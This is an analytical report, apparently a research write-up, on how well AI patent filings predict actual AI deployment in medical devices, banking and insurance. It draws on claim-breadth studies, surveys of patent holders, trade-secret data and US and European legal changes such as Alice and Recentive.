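Claim breadth at filing and claim breadth at grant are separate signals. Claims change between filing and publication in only 8% of patents, so the published claims show roughly what the applicant first asked for. What applicants ask for partly reflects their drafting habits. IPWatchdog's *Pursuit of Extremely Short Patent Claims* (2016) compared two companies that included extremely short independent claims in 13% and 9% of their applications. Such claims remained in 1% or fewer of each company's patents, and the company that tried them less often ended up with slightly more.

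The breadth of a patent's claims at grant better shows what the owner can stop others from doing. In the stroke example, though, the FDA cleared the software about eight months before the patent office would have sent its first reply.

Trends in the breadth of health AI claims also need to be compared with trends across all patents. Granted claims became broader from 1984 to 2004 and then narrower until 2014, which Marco and colleagues tentatively link to stricter quality checks at the patent office. *The Expanding Patent Document* (Crouch, 2026), a study of 7.6 million applications published from 2005 to early 2025, found that the average number of claims had fallen since about 2005, while descriptions grew from about 7,600 words to over 13,000. A fall in the number of claims in health AI applications could be part of this general trend.

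### Pioneer or speculator

A broad claim may come from the first company to work on a problem. That company faces little earlier work, so it can claim the whole idea, which may turn out to have many uses. But a company with no product also tends to write broad claims, because it has no details to include. A narrow claim is also ambiguous. It may describe a system about to ship, or it may come from a company that started late and found only a small gap left to claim.

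The evidence for the pioneer reading is thin. Marco and colleagues tested whether broader patents were more likely to fall in a technical subclass less than a year old, a rough sign of a new field. Claim length made no reliable difference. Each extra independent claim raised the chance by about 0.003 percentage points, which is statistically significant in a sample of 4.9 million patents but too small to be of practical use. The speculator reading has slightly more support, since applications that were later abandoned had shorter claims at publication than those that succeeded (94 words against 111). However, a company can abandon an application and still sell the product.

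Renewal is a more direct sign of commercial value. US patent owners must pay fees 3.5, 7.5 and 11.5 years after grant to keep a patent in force, and an owner who pays all three presumably still thinks it is worth something. Among patents granted from 1994 to 2004, those with shorter claims or more independent claims were more likely to be renewed in full, but the differences were small. One more independent claim went with a chance about 1.3 percentage points higher, and a model with both measures explained only 2% of the variation.

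*Assessing the Impact of Patent Attributes* (2022) found the opposite in India, where patents with a broader technology scope were less likely to be in the higher-value group, judged by how long owners renewed them. The two results don't conflict directly, because technology scope is a different measure from claim length. In line with the US renewal results, an earlier study by Marco and others found that owners of broader patents were more likely to end up in court. A lawsuit is often a sign that a market already exists, as with Progressive's suit against Liberty Mutual.

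The best evidence on commercial outcomes comes from Hegde, Ljungqvist and Raj (2022). *Quick or Broad Patents?* compares start-ups that got broader or narrower patents by luck, because the US patent office assigns applications to examiners more or less at random. Among start-ups that survived, those with broader patents grew faster and later innovated more. Their rivals grew more slowly.

This is good evidence that a broad patent helps its owner, but it doesn't show that breadth is a useful early indicator. The method deliberately removes the link between breadth and the quality of the invention, which a forecaster would rely on. The harm to rivals also complicates forecasts for a whole sector, because slower growth at other firms may offset the owner's gain.

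None of these studies tests whether claim breadth predicts AI deployment in hospitals, banks or insurers. The data for a first test exist for medical devices. Shermatov and colleagues used the number of a firm's AI patents to predict new AI devices, and a researcher could add claim length to the same model.

### What medical AI patents claimed up to 2021

The type of claim may be more informative than its breadth. *Mapping the patent landscape of medical machine learning* (Aboy, Price and Raker, 2023) covers two decades of filings at the US and European patent offices. Its data end in 2021, before the current wave of language-model products.

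*What do patents tell us*, by Liddell, Aboy and Mitchell, reports that the two offices granted 3,479 patents on medical machine learning between 2001 and 2021, and that applications rose from around 250 in 2013 to over 2,500 in 2021. Applicants strongly preferred the US office, even though US court rulings had raised doubts about whether such software could be patented. The largest owner was Siemens, a German company, so the preference wasn't just American companies filing at home. Philips came second. Both companies make scanners, which fits the dominance of radiology among authorised devices, but the patents covered a wide range of medical uses.

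AHA's *Analyzing AI's Explosive Growth and Where Patents Are Concentrated* gives the breakdown by purpose:

| Purpose of the claims | Share of patents |
| --- | --- |
| Detection and classification | 36% |
| Measurement and task analysis | 27% |
| Improvements to technology, such as platform tools and devices | 26% |
| Diagnosis, prognosis, monitoring and treatment | 12% |

Diagnosis alone accounted for about 5%, even counting software that only assists a doctor. Liddell and colleagues concluded that a wave of fully automated systems was not close. That forecast has been reasonably accurate for eye screening, where use of autonomous software barely grew from 2021 to 2023.

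The categories are less reliable than they look because lawyers choose the wording of the claims. The broad claim above would count as classification, although its purpose is to get a stroke diagnosed faster. Diagnostic methods are hard to patent in the US, which gives applicants a reason to describe diagnostic software as measurement, so the 5% may be too low. The breakdown also shows little sign of the note-writing software that became the most common use of AI in US hospitals by 2025.

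*Patent Trends for AI in MedTech*, from the patent firm Mewburn Ellis, gives newer but less detailed figures. In its data, collected in October 2025, publications with both a medical code and the AI code G06N make up about 5.6% of all G06N publications since 1970.

### What the patents leave out

A detailed description could help separate pioneers from speculators, because a company that has built a system can report the training data and how well the system worked. But *The sufficiency of disclosure of medical artificial intelligence patents* (Aboy, Price and colleagues, 2024) reports "substantial gaps in disclosure". According to Mintz's *Patenting AI/ML Life Sciences and TechBio Innovations* (2025), many of the patents don't specify the model's architecture or training data, which makes the inventions hard to reproduce.

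This means that a patent can appear to describe a product when none exists. It also makes matching patents to products harder, because details such as architecture and training data would help distinguish two tools for the same task. But missing detail doesn't prove that there is no product. Mintz points out that companies weigh a stronger patent against giving proprietary information to competitors, so a firm with a finished product may disclose as little as a firm with only an idea. A forecaster can therefore learn more from detail than from its absence. IDx's 2015 application, for example, described how the company trained several networks and chose the best, and patients were using the product 38 months later.

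That study is also becoming history, because patent offices have since pressed applicants for more detail. Sterne Kessler's *Disclosing the Undisclosable*, from March 2026, describes three rulings by the US patent office's appeal board:

- In May 2021 the board accepted a general description of a machine-learning model, because the claim needed only well-known techniques.
- In December 2021 it rejected claims on software that scores a patient's medications and decides which to remove from a list. The application didn't explain the scoring, and said only that the weights might come from an expert or "a machine learning process, or the like".
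- In June 2024 it rejected claims on detecting anomalies with a type of neural network. The examiner had listed 18 missing items, including the architecture, and the application had no working examples.

The medication case illustrates the risk. Its claims describe a tool that a hospital could plausibly want, and a forecaster might easily have counted it as a product in development, but the application left out the scoring method that made the tool work.

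European examiners now raise similar objections, according to Reddie & Grose's *EPO examiners now raising insufficiency objections to AI inventions*. But applicants can meet the European standard without revealing much. GJE's *AI health tech inventions* advises that a high-level account of the model and the general nature of the patient data can be enough.

Recent applications may contain more detail without being much better evidence of a working system. *The Patent Landscape of AI-Based Imaging Diagnostics for Osteoporosis*, a review of patents filed between June 2022 and June 2025, found that many still describe concepts without detailed validation data. Applicants increasingly use AI to draft patents, which is making existing disclosure problems worse, according to Stanford Law School's *Patent Disclosures in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*. If software can write pages of plausible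 technical detail, a long description is weaker evidence that anyone has built the product.

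## Why companies file: surveys of patent holders

The text of a patent may be weak evidence that anyone has built the product. Forecasters can also use surveys in which economists asked patent holders why they filed and, in some cases, whether they ever used the invention.

Most of the evidence comes from three surveys. *Protecting Their Intellectual Assets* (Cohen, Nelson and Walsh, 2000) reports the Carnegie Mellon survey, in which managers of US manufacturing laboratories gave their reasons for filing. *Used, blocking and sleeping patents* (Torrisi, Gambardella and colleagues, 2016) reports a survey that asked inventors in 20 European countries, Israel, the United States and Japan what had become of one of their inventions. *Win, lose or draw?* (Walsh, Lee and Jung, 2016) covers a survey that put similar questions to US inventors and also asked why unused patents had not been used.

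| Survey | Who answered | Patents | Main figures |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cohen and colleagues | 1,478 US manufacturing laboratories, 1994 | Latest product application | Motives: prevent copying 96%, block related patents 82%, prevent lawsuits 59% |
| Torrisi and colleagues | Inventors on 22,567 applications, 2009–2011 | European applications with priority dates in 2003–2005 | Used 60.6%, unused and meant to block rivals 26.3%, unused for other reasons 13.1% |
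| Walsh and colleagues | 1,919 US inventors | Inventions with filings in the US, Europe and Japan, priority dates in 2000–2003 | Used 55%, unused 45% |

Both inventor surveys count a patent as used if the owner put the invention into a product or process, licensed it or started a company with it. The surveys probably overstate how often ordinary patents are used, because companies pay extra to file abroad and do so for inventions they expect more from. Torrisi and colleagues also had to drop inventors who didn't know what had happened to the invention, and these inventors were more common at large firms, which leave more of their patents unused.

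The National Science Board's *Intellectual Property Measures in Context* (2026) cites a much lower figure. An analysis of US defence and small-business research programmes found evidence of commercialisation for 21.5% of the patents, though a search for evidence will miss some use. Half is a reasonable working figure for the share of patents in use.

The surveys barely cover health care, finance and insurance. Cohen and colleagues report motives for 60 medical equipment laboratories and 36 drug laboratories, but for no banks, insurers or hospitals. Walsh and colleagues list only manufacturing industries, and Torrisi and colleagues use broad technology groups, none of which corresponds to finance. The patents all predate the current wave of AI.

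### Blocking rivals

A company can use patents to block substitutes for its product as well as direct copies. To protect nylon, the chemical company Du Pont patented more than 200 substitutes for it in the 1940s. The stroke company could likewise apply for patents on five other ways of ranking scans that it doesn't plan to build. A forecaster who saw all six applications might expect six products, when the company plans only one.

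Medical equipment laboratories named blocking as a motive more often (93%) than manufacturers in general (82%). The inventor surveys suggest that discounting such patents would be a mistake. Blocking was an important motive for about 67% of the patents that Torrisi and colleagues studied. Their figures imply that owners left about 39% of these blocking patents unused, compared with about 40% of the rest.

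Walsh and colleagues got a similar result. Owners had commercialised 59% of the patents with a strong blocking or defensive motive and 60% of those with a strong commercial motive. The groups overlap, since 72% of the patents with a strong blocking motive also had a strong commercial motive. Inventors answered after they knew whether the patent had been commercialised, which should have exaggerated any link between motive and use. Even knowing why each company filed would therefore help a forecaster very little.

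Most non-use has more ordinary causes. Walsh and colleagues obtained reasons for 625 unused patents, and inventors could give more than one.

| Reason the patent was unused | Share |
| --- | --- |
| Owner still exploring commercial uses | 48% |
| Blocking other firms | 35% |
| Technology or market had changed | 30% |
| Preventing rivals from designing around another patent | 24% |
| Owner had shrunk that line of business | 21% |

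Keeping rivals out was the only type of reason for 6% of these patents, or about 3% of all patents in the survey. It was at least part of the reason for 17% of all patents. Torrisi and colleagues' figure of 26% is higher because it includes any unused patent for which blocking was an important motive at filing. Strategic patenting (filing for reasons other than protecting a product) causes some false alarms, but commercial failure and delay seem to cause more.

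Some of the unused patents may have been used later. Inventors answered the survey four to seven years after the application, and in about half of the cases the owner had not given up on using the patent. A forecast of a product within five years would have been wrong for those patents, but a longer forecast might have been right.

Owners left nearly half of the chemical and pharmaceutical patents in Torrisi and colleagues' sample unused, compared with 24% of those in consumer goods and construction. Walsh and colleagues found that keeping rivals out played some part in 26% of unused drug patents and 50% of those in a mixed manufacturing group that includes medical devices. Those two shares are based on only 27 and 40 patents, respectively.

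### Bargaining and lawsuits

A company that makes complicated products can hardly avoid other firms' patents, because an electronic device may contain hundreds of patentable parts. Rivals often agree to a cross-licence, which lets each use the other's patents, and the size of each portfolio affects the terms. An interviewee in the electronics industry told Cohen and colleagues that if one company has 10 good patents and the other has 15, the first pays for the difference of five. By that reasoning, an extra patent is worth money even if nobody builds the invention.

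Patents also help a company respond when a rival sues, because it can search its own portfolio for patents the rival may be infringing. An earlier study of semiconductor firms, which Cohen and colleagues cite, found that a firm under threat typically sent back "a pound or two" of copies of its own patents. The two sides then usually agreed to a cross-licence. This defensive patenting works even with weak patents, because they only have to make a lawsuit expensive.

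Medical equipment laboratories were more likely than manufacturers overall to say they filed partly to strengthen their position in negotiations (58% compared with 47%) and to prevent lawsuits (65% compared with 59%). The overall figure for lawsuits rises to 74% when Cohen and colleagues weight each laboratory by its number of applications, so laboratories that file more tend to name this motive more often. If banks are similar, the wish to prevent lawsuits could have influenced many of the AI patents in banking, where three banks file most of them.

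Defensive motives can also grow over time. US patent grants rose by 78% between 1983 and 1995, while infringement suits more than doubled. Cohen and colleagues suspect that a few very visible court victories set off races to build patent portfolios. They can't confirm this, because they asked about motives in only one year.

Some firms protect themselves without filing by publishing part of an invention, so that nobody else can patent it, and keeping the rest secret. Patent counts don't include these inventions, even when they are in use.

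### Investors, staff bonuses and subsidies

Nearly half of the laboratories (48%) filed partly to improve the reputation of the firm or its employees, and smaller firms were more likely to do so. The National Science Board notes that new firms may seek patents to help raise money, since investors may see patents as assets and signs of future profit. This makes a start-up's filing hard to interpret, because the company may have filed before it had a working product and then built one with the money it raised.

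A bonus for each filing would also produce applications with no product behind them. Managers at only 6% of laboratories said they filed to measure their technical staff's performance (5% in medical equipment and 14% in drugs), though they may not know what motivates individual engineers. Torrisi and colleagues argue that inventors' rewards depend on how commercially useful the invention is, which should favour patents that end up in use. None of the three surveys reports how many filings result from bonuses.

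Government subsidies can have a much larger effect, most clearly in China. Rech, Musa and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting financial distress in dynamic environments*, studied listed Chinese companies outside finance from 2007 to 2023. They link a rise in AI patents in 2019 and 2020 to the 2017 national AI plan and the provincial subsidies and targets that accompanied it. Subsidies are much larger for invention patents, which cover new technical solutions, than for patents on minor improvements or designs. Rech and colleagues say this helps explain why invention patents dominate.

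They also warn that pressure from above can lead companies to adopt AI for show, or to relabel existing work as AI. Because of the publication delay, applications filed in 2018 appear in counts for 2019 and 2020, so a forecaster could mistake the effect of an old policy for new demand.

Guidetti and colleagues found that universities and the public sector also account for a substantial part of China's patenting in AI and robotics, whereas US patenting is more market-led. A university can patent a diagnostic method without having a product to sell. Subsidies and university filing may have distorted the 2023 forecast of AI by medical specialty, since two thirds of the patents it used came from the Chinese patent office.

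### Banks and the AI laboratories

Banks may have a newer reason to file, which is to protect themselves against companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic. Evident argued in November 2025 that patents could help them do this, though it reported that most of the 50 banks it tracks don't think patents are worth the trouble. That week OpenAI had made a deal with Intuit, which makes tax and finance software, to offer credit recommendations and tax answers inside ChatGPT. A bank could lose direct contact with customers who begin to use another company's chatbot for their finances. Patents on the bank's own customer tools would make those tools a little harder to imitate.

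Two of Evident's observations fit this account. Customer service is the most common subject of banks' generative AI patents, and Bank of America has filed more than 25 AI patents that now support CashPro, a platform for corporate treasurers used by over 70% of the bank's corporate clients. But this is Evident's interpretation rather than a survey of banks' motives, and Evident had just launched a patent tracker for its members.

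If Evident is right, these filings are more likely than most to describe a real product. They may still be poor early indicators, since a bank has the most reason to protect a tool that customers already like. Growth in filings could also reflect fear of the AI laboratories rather than faster adoption. It is too early to check, because applications with priority dates in November 2025 will not become public until about May 2027.

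### Secrecy

So far the errors have concerned patents without products. Secrecy causes the opposite error, systems in use without patents.

The best figures come from the US government's National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics. Its *Importance of types of intellectual property protections to companies* covers companies that spent at least $50,000 on research and development in 2022. Utility patents are patents on inventions rather than on a product's appearance.

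| Industry | Trade secrets "very important" | Utility patents "very important" |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Finance and insurance | 80.4% | 5.9% |
| Software publishers | 45.0% | 16.2% |
| Health care services | 25.0% | 21.4% |
| Medical equipment and supplies | 57.9% | 44.7% |
| Electromedical and radiation devices | 70.6% | 70.6% |
| All industries | 45.5% | 28.1% |

Finance and insurance companies value secrecy far more than patents, and 88% of them said utility patents were not important. Makers of electromedical devices value the two equally. These figures support the expectation that patents give better warning of AI in medical devices than in banking or insurance. However, the figures cover all kinds of inventions and information, not only AI, and a trade secret may be a customer list rather than a model.

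The results change when surveys include companies that do little or no research. NCSES's *Importance of trade secrets, by industry* shows that in 2018 only 11.3% of all US finance and insurance companies called trade secrets very important, while 79.5% called them not at all important. Many of these companies are probably small agencies and brokers with no trade secrets to protect. NCSES's *Companies with intellectual property protection methods, by industry* shows that in 2021, 8.4% of finance and insurance companies had trade secrets, about ten times the 0.8% that had utility patents. In medical equipment, the shares were 16.7% and 13.0%.

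In the Carnegie Mellon survey, manufacturers said patents effectively protected 35% of their new products but only 23% of their new processes, while secrecy protected about 51% of both. Rivals can buy and examine a product, but a process stays inside the factory, so it is easier to keep secret and copying is harder to detect. A credit, fraud or pricing model is more like a process. In the same survey, 24% of laboratories gave having to disclose an invention as their main reason for not patenting it.

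Insurers' lawyers give similar reasons in Managing IP's *Insurtech patent filings will grow as innovation becomes more important*, an article about the growth in filings in 2017. One senior lawyer at a large insurer said companies were interested in fraud detection but not patenting it, because they didn't want to reveal how their security worked. Insurers were also considering protecting AI that is hard to explain as a trade secret, since a patent on it might be impossible to enforce.

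Many US health insurers already use AI for fraud detection, but a forecaster who searched for patents on these systems might have found hardly any, except those held by vendors.

### When the share in use changes

Unused patents do not necessarily ruin a forecast. The useful number is:

new systems in use = filings × share used + systems in use without a patent

If the share of patents used stays at half, the patent count still shows the right growth in use. The forecast goes wrong when the share changes or when companies switch between patents and secrecy. The table compares an early year with a later one in four cases, using invented numbers.

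| What happens | Filings | Share used | New systems in use, including secret ones |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Use and filings grow together | 100 → 200 | 50% → 50% | 50 → 100 |
| Lawsuits prompt 100 extra defensive filings | 100 → 200 | 50% → 25% | 50 → 50 |
| Companies stop filing on 30 inventions they would never use | 100 → 70 | 50% → 71% | 50 → 50 |
| Companies keep 30 working systems secret instead of filing | 100 → 70 | 50% → 29% | 50 → 50 |

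In the first two cases filings double, but use doubles in only one of them. In the last two, filings fall by 30% with no change in use. Insurers' filings fell by roughly that much after 2020, while surveys kept finding more AI use. The count alone can't show whether insurers cut idle filings, moved to secrecy or actually slowed down. Lawyers at Allstate and The Hartford had expected filings to keep rising.

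Walsh and colleagues mention an internal audit at the telephone company AT&T, which had commercialised almost half of more than 9,000 patents from the 1930s. That share is close to the 55% among US inventors some 70 years later, though the samples have little else in common. Differences between countries are larger. In Torrisi and colleagues' sample, owners used 64% of US patents but 54% of Japanese ones.

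A change of that size within one country would matter for modest trends. If the used share fell from 64% to 54% while filings rose by 20%, the number of new patented systems in use would barely change. But it could not account for the fastest growth. Evident puts growth in bank AI patents at 78% a year. At that pace, the used share would have had to fall from 60% to about 11% over three years for use to stay flat.

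AI booms probably lower the share of patents that are used. Torrisi and colleagues found more unused blocking patents where several parties had competed for the same invention, and Walsh and colleagues also found that competition favoured blocking over commercial use. Filings may therefore grow faster than use when many firms rush into the same kind of AI. This is uncertain, because the total number of firms filing in a technical field made no clear difference in Torrisi and colleagues' data.

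### Corrections that arrive in time

Analysts try to remove low-value patents by looking at renewals, filings in several countries and later citations. These corrections are useful for studying the past, but a forecaster needs them before deployment. The stroke company's application became public in July 2023, about eight months before the FDA cleared the software in March 2024. The table shows when each correction would have become available.

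| Correction | Available | Compared with clearance |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Use of the international filing route | July 2023 | 8 months before |
| Countries where the company finally pursues a patent | By about July 2024 | 4 months after |
| First citation by an applicant who read the published application | About January 2025 | 10 months after |
| Citations over five years from publication | July 2028 | 52 months after |
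| First US renewal payment | Mid-2028 at the earliest | More than 4 years after |

Renewals come latest because the first US renewal fee is due three and a half years after grant. European applicants start paying while their applications are still under examination, so a decision to drop one can show up sooner. Renewal is an imperfect sign of use, since companies also pay to keep patents that block rivals.

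Citations arrive late because the citing applications are secret at first. Citations are also few. The patents in Walsh and colleagues' survey had received an average of just over two. An early count would therefore be zero for most patents, whether or not anyone was using the invention.

Of the usual corrections, only filing in several countries can be known early enough to help an early indicator. Applicants who choose the international route must normally do so within 12 months of the priority date, so the choice is visible when the application is published. But it only partly separates used patents from unused ones. Torrisi and colleagues found that inventions with more foreign filings were less likely to be sleeping (unused and not meant to block anyone), but no more likely to be in commercial use. The measure is also biased against banks and insurers that operate only in the United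 States and so rarely file abroad.

The number of named inventors and the size of the firm's patent portfolio are also known at publication and may help more. Patents with more inventors were more likely to be in use, perhaps because companies put larger teams on projects they care about. Patents from firms with large portfolios were more likely to go unused, so a forecaster could give them less weight. This would be a small improvement at best, and nobody has tested it on AI patents in these sectors.

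Although renewals and citations come late, an analyst could use those on old patents to estimate what share of each owner's filings turned out to matter, then apply that share to the owner's new applications. This works only if the share is stable. In the lawsuit example above, applying the early year's 50% share to 200 filings would give an estimate of 100 new systems, twice the true number.

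## Changes in patent law as natural tests

An owner's past patents predict its new ones well only while its reasons for filing stay the same, and a court ruling can change those reasons suddenly. Researchers can use such rulings as natural experiments. A ruling doesn't immediately change the software that banks and hospitals use, so if filings jump or fall right after one, the law is probably the cause.

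The most important rulings concern patent eligibility, which is whether a kind of invention can be patented at all. US courts exclude laws of nature, natural phenomena and abstract ideas. A link between a blood marker and a disease may count as a law of nature, and a formula for pricing a loan or an insurance policy may count as an abstract idea, so AI inventions in all three sectors can be ineligible.

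### State Street and business methods

In State Street (1998), the Federal Circuit, the appeals court for US patent cases, ruled that software for managing a group of mutual funds could qualify for a patent. This ended a common belief that business methods could not be patented. Applications in class 705, the former US patent class for business methods, rose several-fold over the next few years.

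The State Street ruling is a weak natural test because the technology was changing too. Companies were rushing to sell, lend and trade over the internet, and many would have filed more applications anyway. Forecasters at the time could hardly have used the surge in filings, since US applications then stayed secret until grant. A chart of finance or insurance patents that starts in the mid-1990s will still show a boom caused partly by the change in law.

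### Mayo and diagnostics

In Mayo (2012), the Supreme Court struck down patents on adjusting a drug's dose according to the level of its by-products in a patient's blood. It held that the link between the level and the right dose was a law of nature, and that telling doctors to apply it added nothing inventive.

Filewrapper's *Tracking the Mayo Effect* (2016) describes an early study of patent applications in personalised medicine. In the study, the share of examiners' written replies that included an eligibility rejection rose from 15.9% before the *Mayo* ruling to 86.4% after it.

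Filings did not collapse, however. In *Molecular Diagnostic Patenting After Mayo v. Prometheus*, Chien and colleagues (2025) studied applications and grants from 2010 to 2019 using a difference-in-differences design, which subtracts the change in a comparison group from the change in the affected group to remove influences common to both. Patents became harder to get and applicants changed their claims, but the total number of diagnostic patents did not fall. The study found some evidence of a decline among small US firms relative to the comparison group.

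A forecaster counting diagnostic patents could therefore have ignored the Mayo decision, unless the forecast depended on small companies. Anyone measuring claim breadth would have had to account for it, because the claims became narrower for legal reasons. The result may not apply to AI, since molecular diagnostics are mostly laboratory tests, and software that reads scans is more likely to be affected by the rule against patenting abstract ideas.

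### Alice and software

Alice Corporation owned patents on a computer system that acts as a go-between in financial trades to make sure both sides can pay. In June 2014 the Supreme Court held that this was an abstract idea, and that running it on an ordinary computer didn't make it patentable. Examiners now ask whether a claim is directed to an abstract idea and, if so, whether it adds an "inventive concept". The court didn't define "abstract", which left examiners a lot of room to disagree.

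*Adjusting to Alice* (Toole and Pairolero, 2020), a study by the patent office's own economists, has the cleanest measurement of how examiners responded to the ruling. It found that the likelihood of an eligibility rejection in the examiner's first reply rose by 31% in affected fields within 18 months. Toole and Pairolero compared 33 technology classes that had come up in court cases about abstract ideas with 382 that had not. They included only applications filed before the ruling, so no applicant could have written one in response to it. Their data start in 2013 to limit the influence of Bilski, a 2010 case in which the Supreme Court refused a patent on hedging against price changes.

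The effect was partly reversible. In January 2019 the patent office issued guidance telling examiners to allow an abstract idea if the claim put it to a practical use. A year later the likelihood of an eligibility rejection in the affected classes had fallen by 25%. No court had changed the law, so new guidance alone can start a new legal period.

These figures cover only examiners' decisions on existing applications. *Intellectual Property Protection Lost and Competition* (Acikalin, Caskurlu and colleagues, 2024) summarises the main source on new applications, Kesan and Wang (2020). Monthly applications fell by 12% to 31% in the affected fields, which include finance and bioinformatics, and by 29.5% in business methods. In bioinformatics, eligibility rejections rose from about 18% to about 72% of final decisions, and the rate was almost the same for applications filed before and after the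 ruling. Having time to adapt seems to have helped applicants little.

Managing IP's *US business method patent applications fall 52.4% after Alice* gives a much larger figure, but it appeared in 2015, when many applications filed after June 2014 were still unpublished. Those missing applications probably explain a good part of the gap between 52.4% and 29.5%.

Acikalin and colleagues estimated how Alice affected patent grants. They trained a language model to distinguish applications that examiners had rejected under Alice from patents granted under similar codes. It classified about 80% of a test set correctly, compared with 67% for always guessing "granted". They used it to score patents in the 20 most affected areas by how likely they were to be rejected under Alice. Among patents filed after the ruling and granted in 2017, the share with the highest scores was 38% of its 2011–2013 level.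 From this they estimate that Alice reduced grants by at least 3,237 a year, about a tenth of the number granted in those areas in 2013.

Some of those patents may have been delayed rather than prevented. A patent filed after June 2014 and granted in 2017 spent at most three and a half years at the patent office, and applications that receive an eligibility rejection tend to take longer. But the team found a similar pattern in applications, so delay can't be the whole explanation.

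### Did companies use less software after Alice?

If filings track use, a fall in filings of 12% to 31% should have come with less new software in use. None of these studies measures use in hospitals, banks or insurers, but the indirect evidence mostly suggests that use of new software did not fall.

Acikalin and colleagues found that large firms with exposed patents did not change their research spending, and their sales increased. Small firms with exposed patents spent more on research but lost profits and value, and they turned to non-disclosure agreements to protect their ideas. This shift toward secrecy resembles the earlier hypothetical example in which companies keep 30 of 100 systems secret. The actual fall in business-method filings was coincidentally about the same size.

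Other studies of Alice disagree about who gained, but none reports a collapse:

- Helmers and Love (2025), in *Patent Protection and Software Firm Financing*, compared software start-ups with more and less exposure to the ruling. The exposed ones did no better or worse in raising money or finding a buyer.
- *The Scope of Software Patent Protection in the Digital Age* links narrower protection to more open-source activity and better sales at software firms.
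- Jurek (2023), in *Essay on Innovation and Finance*, found that large affected firms created fewer jobs and opened fewer new establishments, with no effect on the entry of new firms.

Jurek's result is the best evidence that Alice did some damage to the real economy, but a firm that opens fewer offices may still use more software in the ones it has.

Job adverts are the closest thing to a measure of AI use in these years. In Hunt and colleagues' data, AI's share of US adverts grew faster after 2016, and from 2007 to 2019 it grew most in finance and insurance. A forecaster who read the drop in business-method filings as falling interest would have expected the opposite.

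### Machine-learning patents since 2025

Recentive Analytics had patents on using machine learning to schedule live events and to decide which programmes television stations show. In April 2025 the Federal Circuit held them ineligible. According to *"Do it on AI" claims are Abstract Ideas* (Crouch, 2025), the court limited its holding to patents that claim no more than "the application of generic machine learning to new data environments", without improving the models. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case on 8 December 2025 (docket for *Recentive Analytics, Inc. v. Fox Corp*, 2025).

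Three days earlier the patent office had moved in the other direction, when Kim (2025), in *Advance notice of change to the MPEP*, told examiners to take account of Desjardins, a September decision by the office's own review panel. The application claimed a way of training a model on new tasks without losing what it had learned on earlier ones. The panel accepted that the training method was mathematics, but found the claims eligible because they improved how the model itself worked. The memo presents this as consistent with existing practice. Bloomberg Government's *AI Patent Eligibility Has Shifted With One Machine-Learning Case* (2026) nevertheless reports that the office had been treating AI applications more favourably than it had in years.

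The effect has already reached health care and business methods. ILN IP Insider's *The Recent Expansion of Patent Eligibility for AI Inventions Before the USPTO* (2025) describes a November 2025 case in which the USPTO's appeal board reversed the rejection of a machine-learning system that converts electronic health records from different sources. Fish & Richardson's *PTAB Reverses 101 Rejection Under Desjardins Framework* reports that the board also reversed the rejection of an AI-based business method.

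The courts were still striking down such patents in 2026. The Federal Circuit reversed a lower court that had upheld claims on calculating profitability (Esfandiari, 2026, *CAFC Finds Profitability-Calculation Patent Claims Ineligible*). In October it also found claims on treating patients through remote devices ineligible (Esfandiari, 2026, *Federal Circuit Affirms Section 101 Dismissal Over Method for Treating Patients*). In November the Supreme Court declined to hear two more eligibility cases (Brachmann, 2026, *SCOTUS Denies Two Petitions Challenging Federal Circuit's Section 101 Analysis*). Osenga's *The Supreme Court Broke Patent Eligibility* (2026) urged Congress to settle the question, and appeared the week a Senate committee was due to examine a bill on the subject.

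A company may now find it easier to get an AI patent than to enforce one. That favours firms that want large portfolios for bargaining, and it would raise filings even if AI use did not change.

Recentive and Desjardins together shift patents towards companies that improve models and away from companies that apply them. Training a standard model on an insurer's claims data or a bank's loan data is close to what Recentive excludes, and is probably among the most common ways those sectors use AI. Makers of scan-reading software are less affected, because they can often claim a better way of processing images. If this continues, patents will become an even less reliable indicator of AI use in banking and insurance, and the gap between those sectors and medical devices will widen.

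Nobody can measure the effect on new filings yet. The patent office started publishing applications with priority dates after Recentive in October 2026, and those that follow Desjardins will appear from about March 2027. Grants will change sooner because examiners apply new guidance to pending applications, so a jump in AI grants in 2026 could consist mostly of older inventions that the office now treats more favorably.

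### The European test

European law excludes business methods, mathematical methods and computer programs "as such" from patenting. In practice, almost any claim that mentions a computer gets past this exclusion. The European Patent Office then asks whether the invention is inventive, and counts only the features that help solve a technical problem. For example, a neural network that spots irregular heartbeats in a heart monitor makes a technical contribution, but a better formula for pricing an insurance policy doesn't, because the problem it solves is commercial.

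Europe's patentability test keeps European counts of finance and insurance patents low, whatever AI banks and insurers use. But the Alice ruling didn't change that test, so European filings under the same code could serve as a comparison group for US filings. The comparison works better for health care than for finance, which has few European filings. Many European applications also begin as US ones, and a US company that gives up on a patent at home may not file in Europe either. That would lower European filings too and make the ruling's effect look smaller than it was.

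### Lighter rules for medical devices

Sector regulators can also affect patent filings. In *Regulating the Innovators*, Rogers (2025) studied what happened when the FDA moved established types of medical device to a lighter class of regulation. Class III, for the riskiest devices, generally requires premarket approval with clinical evidence, at an average cost of $75 million. Class II usually requires only 510(k) clearance, at about $24 million. Class I generally requires little more than registration.

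Rogers compared each reclassified device type with others that stayed where they were, using three comparison groups:

- types with similar patenting beforehand
- types that treat similar conditions
- types that the FDA reclassified only later, after the period studied

The third group is useful because the FDA eventually judged those devices suitable for lighter rules too. Rogers counted patents by searching their texts for words from the FDA's device descriptions. Trends in the reclassified and comparison types were similar for a decade before the change.

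Moving from Class III to Class II raised patents and device submissions by 140% to more than 300%, depending on the comparison group. In an earlier draft, which Fiedler summarises in *Comments on "Regulating the Innovators"*, the increase was about 15 patents a year from a base of 8. Patents rose by 62% after the move from Class II to Class I, but this was not statistically significant with Rogers's preferred comparison group.

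The FDA's announcements of moves to Class II were a better early indicator than patents. The FDA usually announced a move about two years before it took effect. Submissions jumped as soon as the new rules applied, partly because firms had finished products waiting and partly because some devices were already on sale in Europe. Patenting rose only gradually from the announcement. Even an application filed on the day of the announcement would have become public just six months before submissions jumped, and most were filed later.

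Unlike Alice, these changes moved patents and products in the same direction, so the rise in filings was an accurate but late signal. The evidence is limited because the main analysis includes only 12 device types that moved from Class III to Class II, all of them established technologies such as soft contact lenses, and because authorisation does not show that a device was used.

The findings suggest, by analogy, that patents on AI devices would rise if the FDA eased its rules on them. If the agency instead stopped treating some software as a device, filings might still rise, but there would be no authorisations to compare them with. Regulation can also shift where companies innovate, as when US banks moved their work away from tightly regulated states.

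### Comparing filings across legal changes

The simplest precaution is to compare filings only within one legal period and one classification code. The table lists the approximate legal periods for the United States.

| Period | Legal change | Health care | Banking and insurance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
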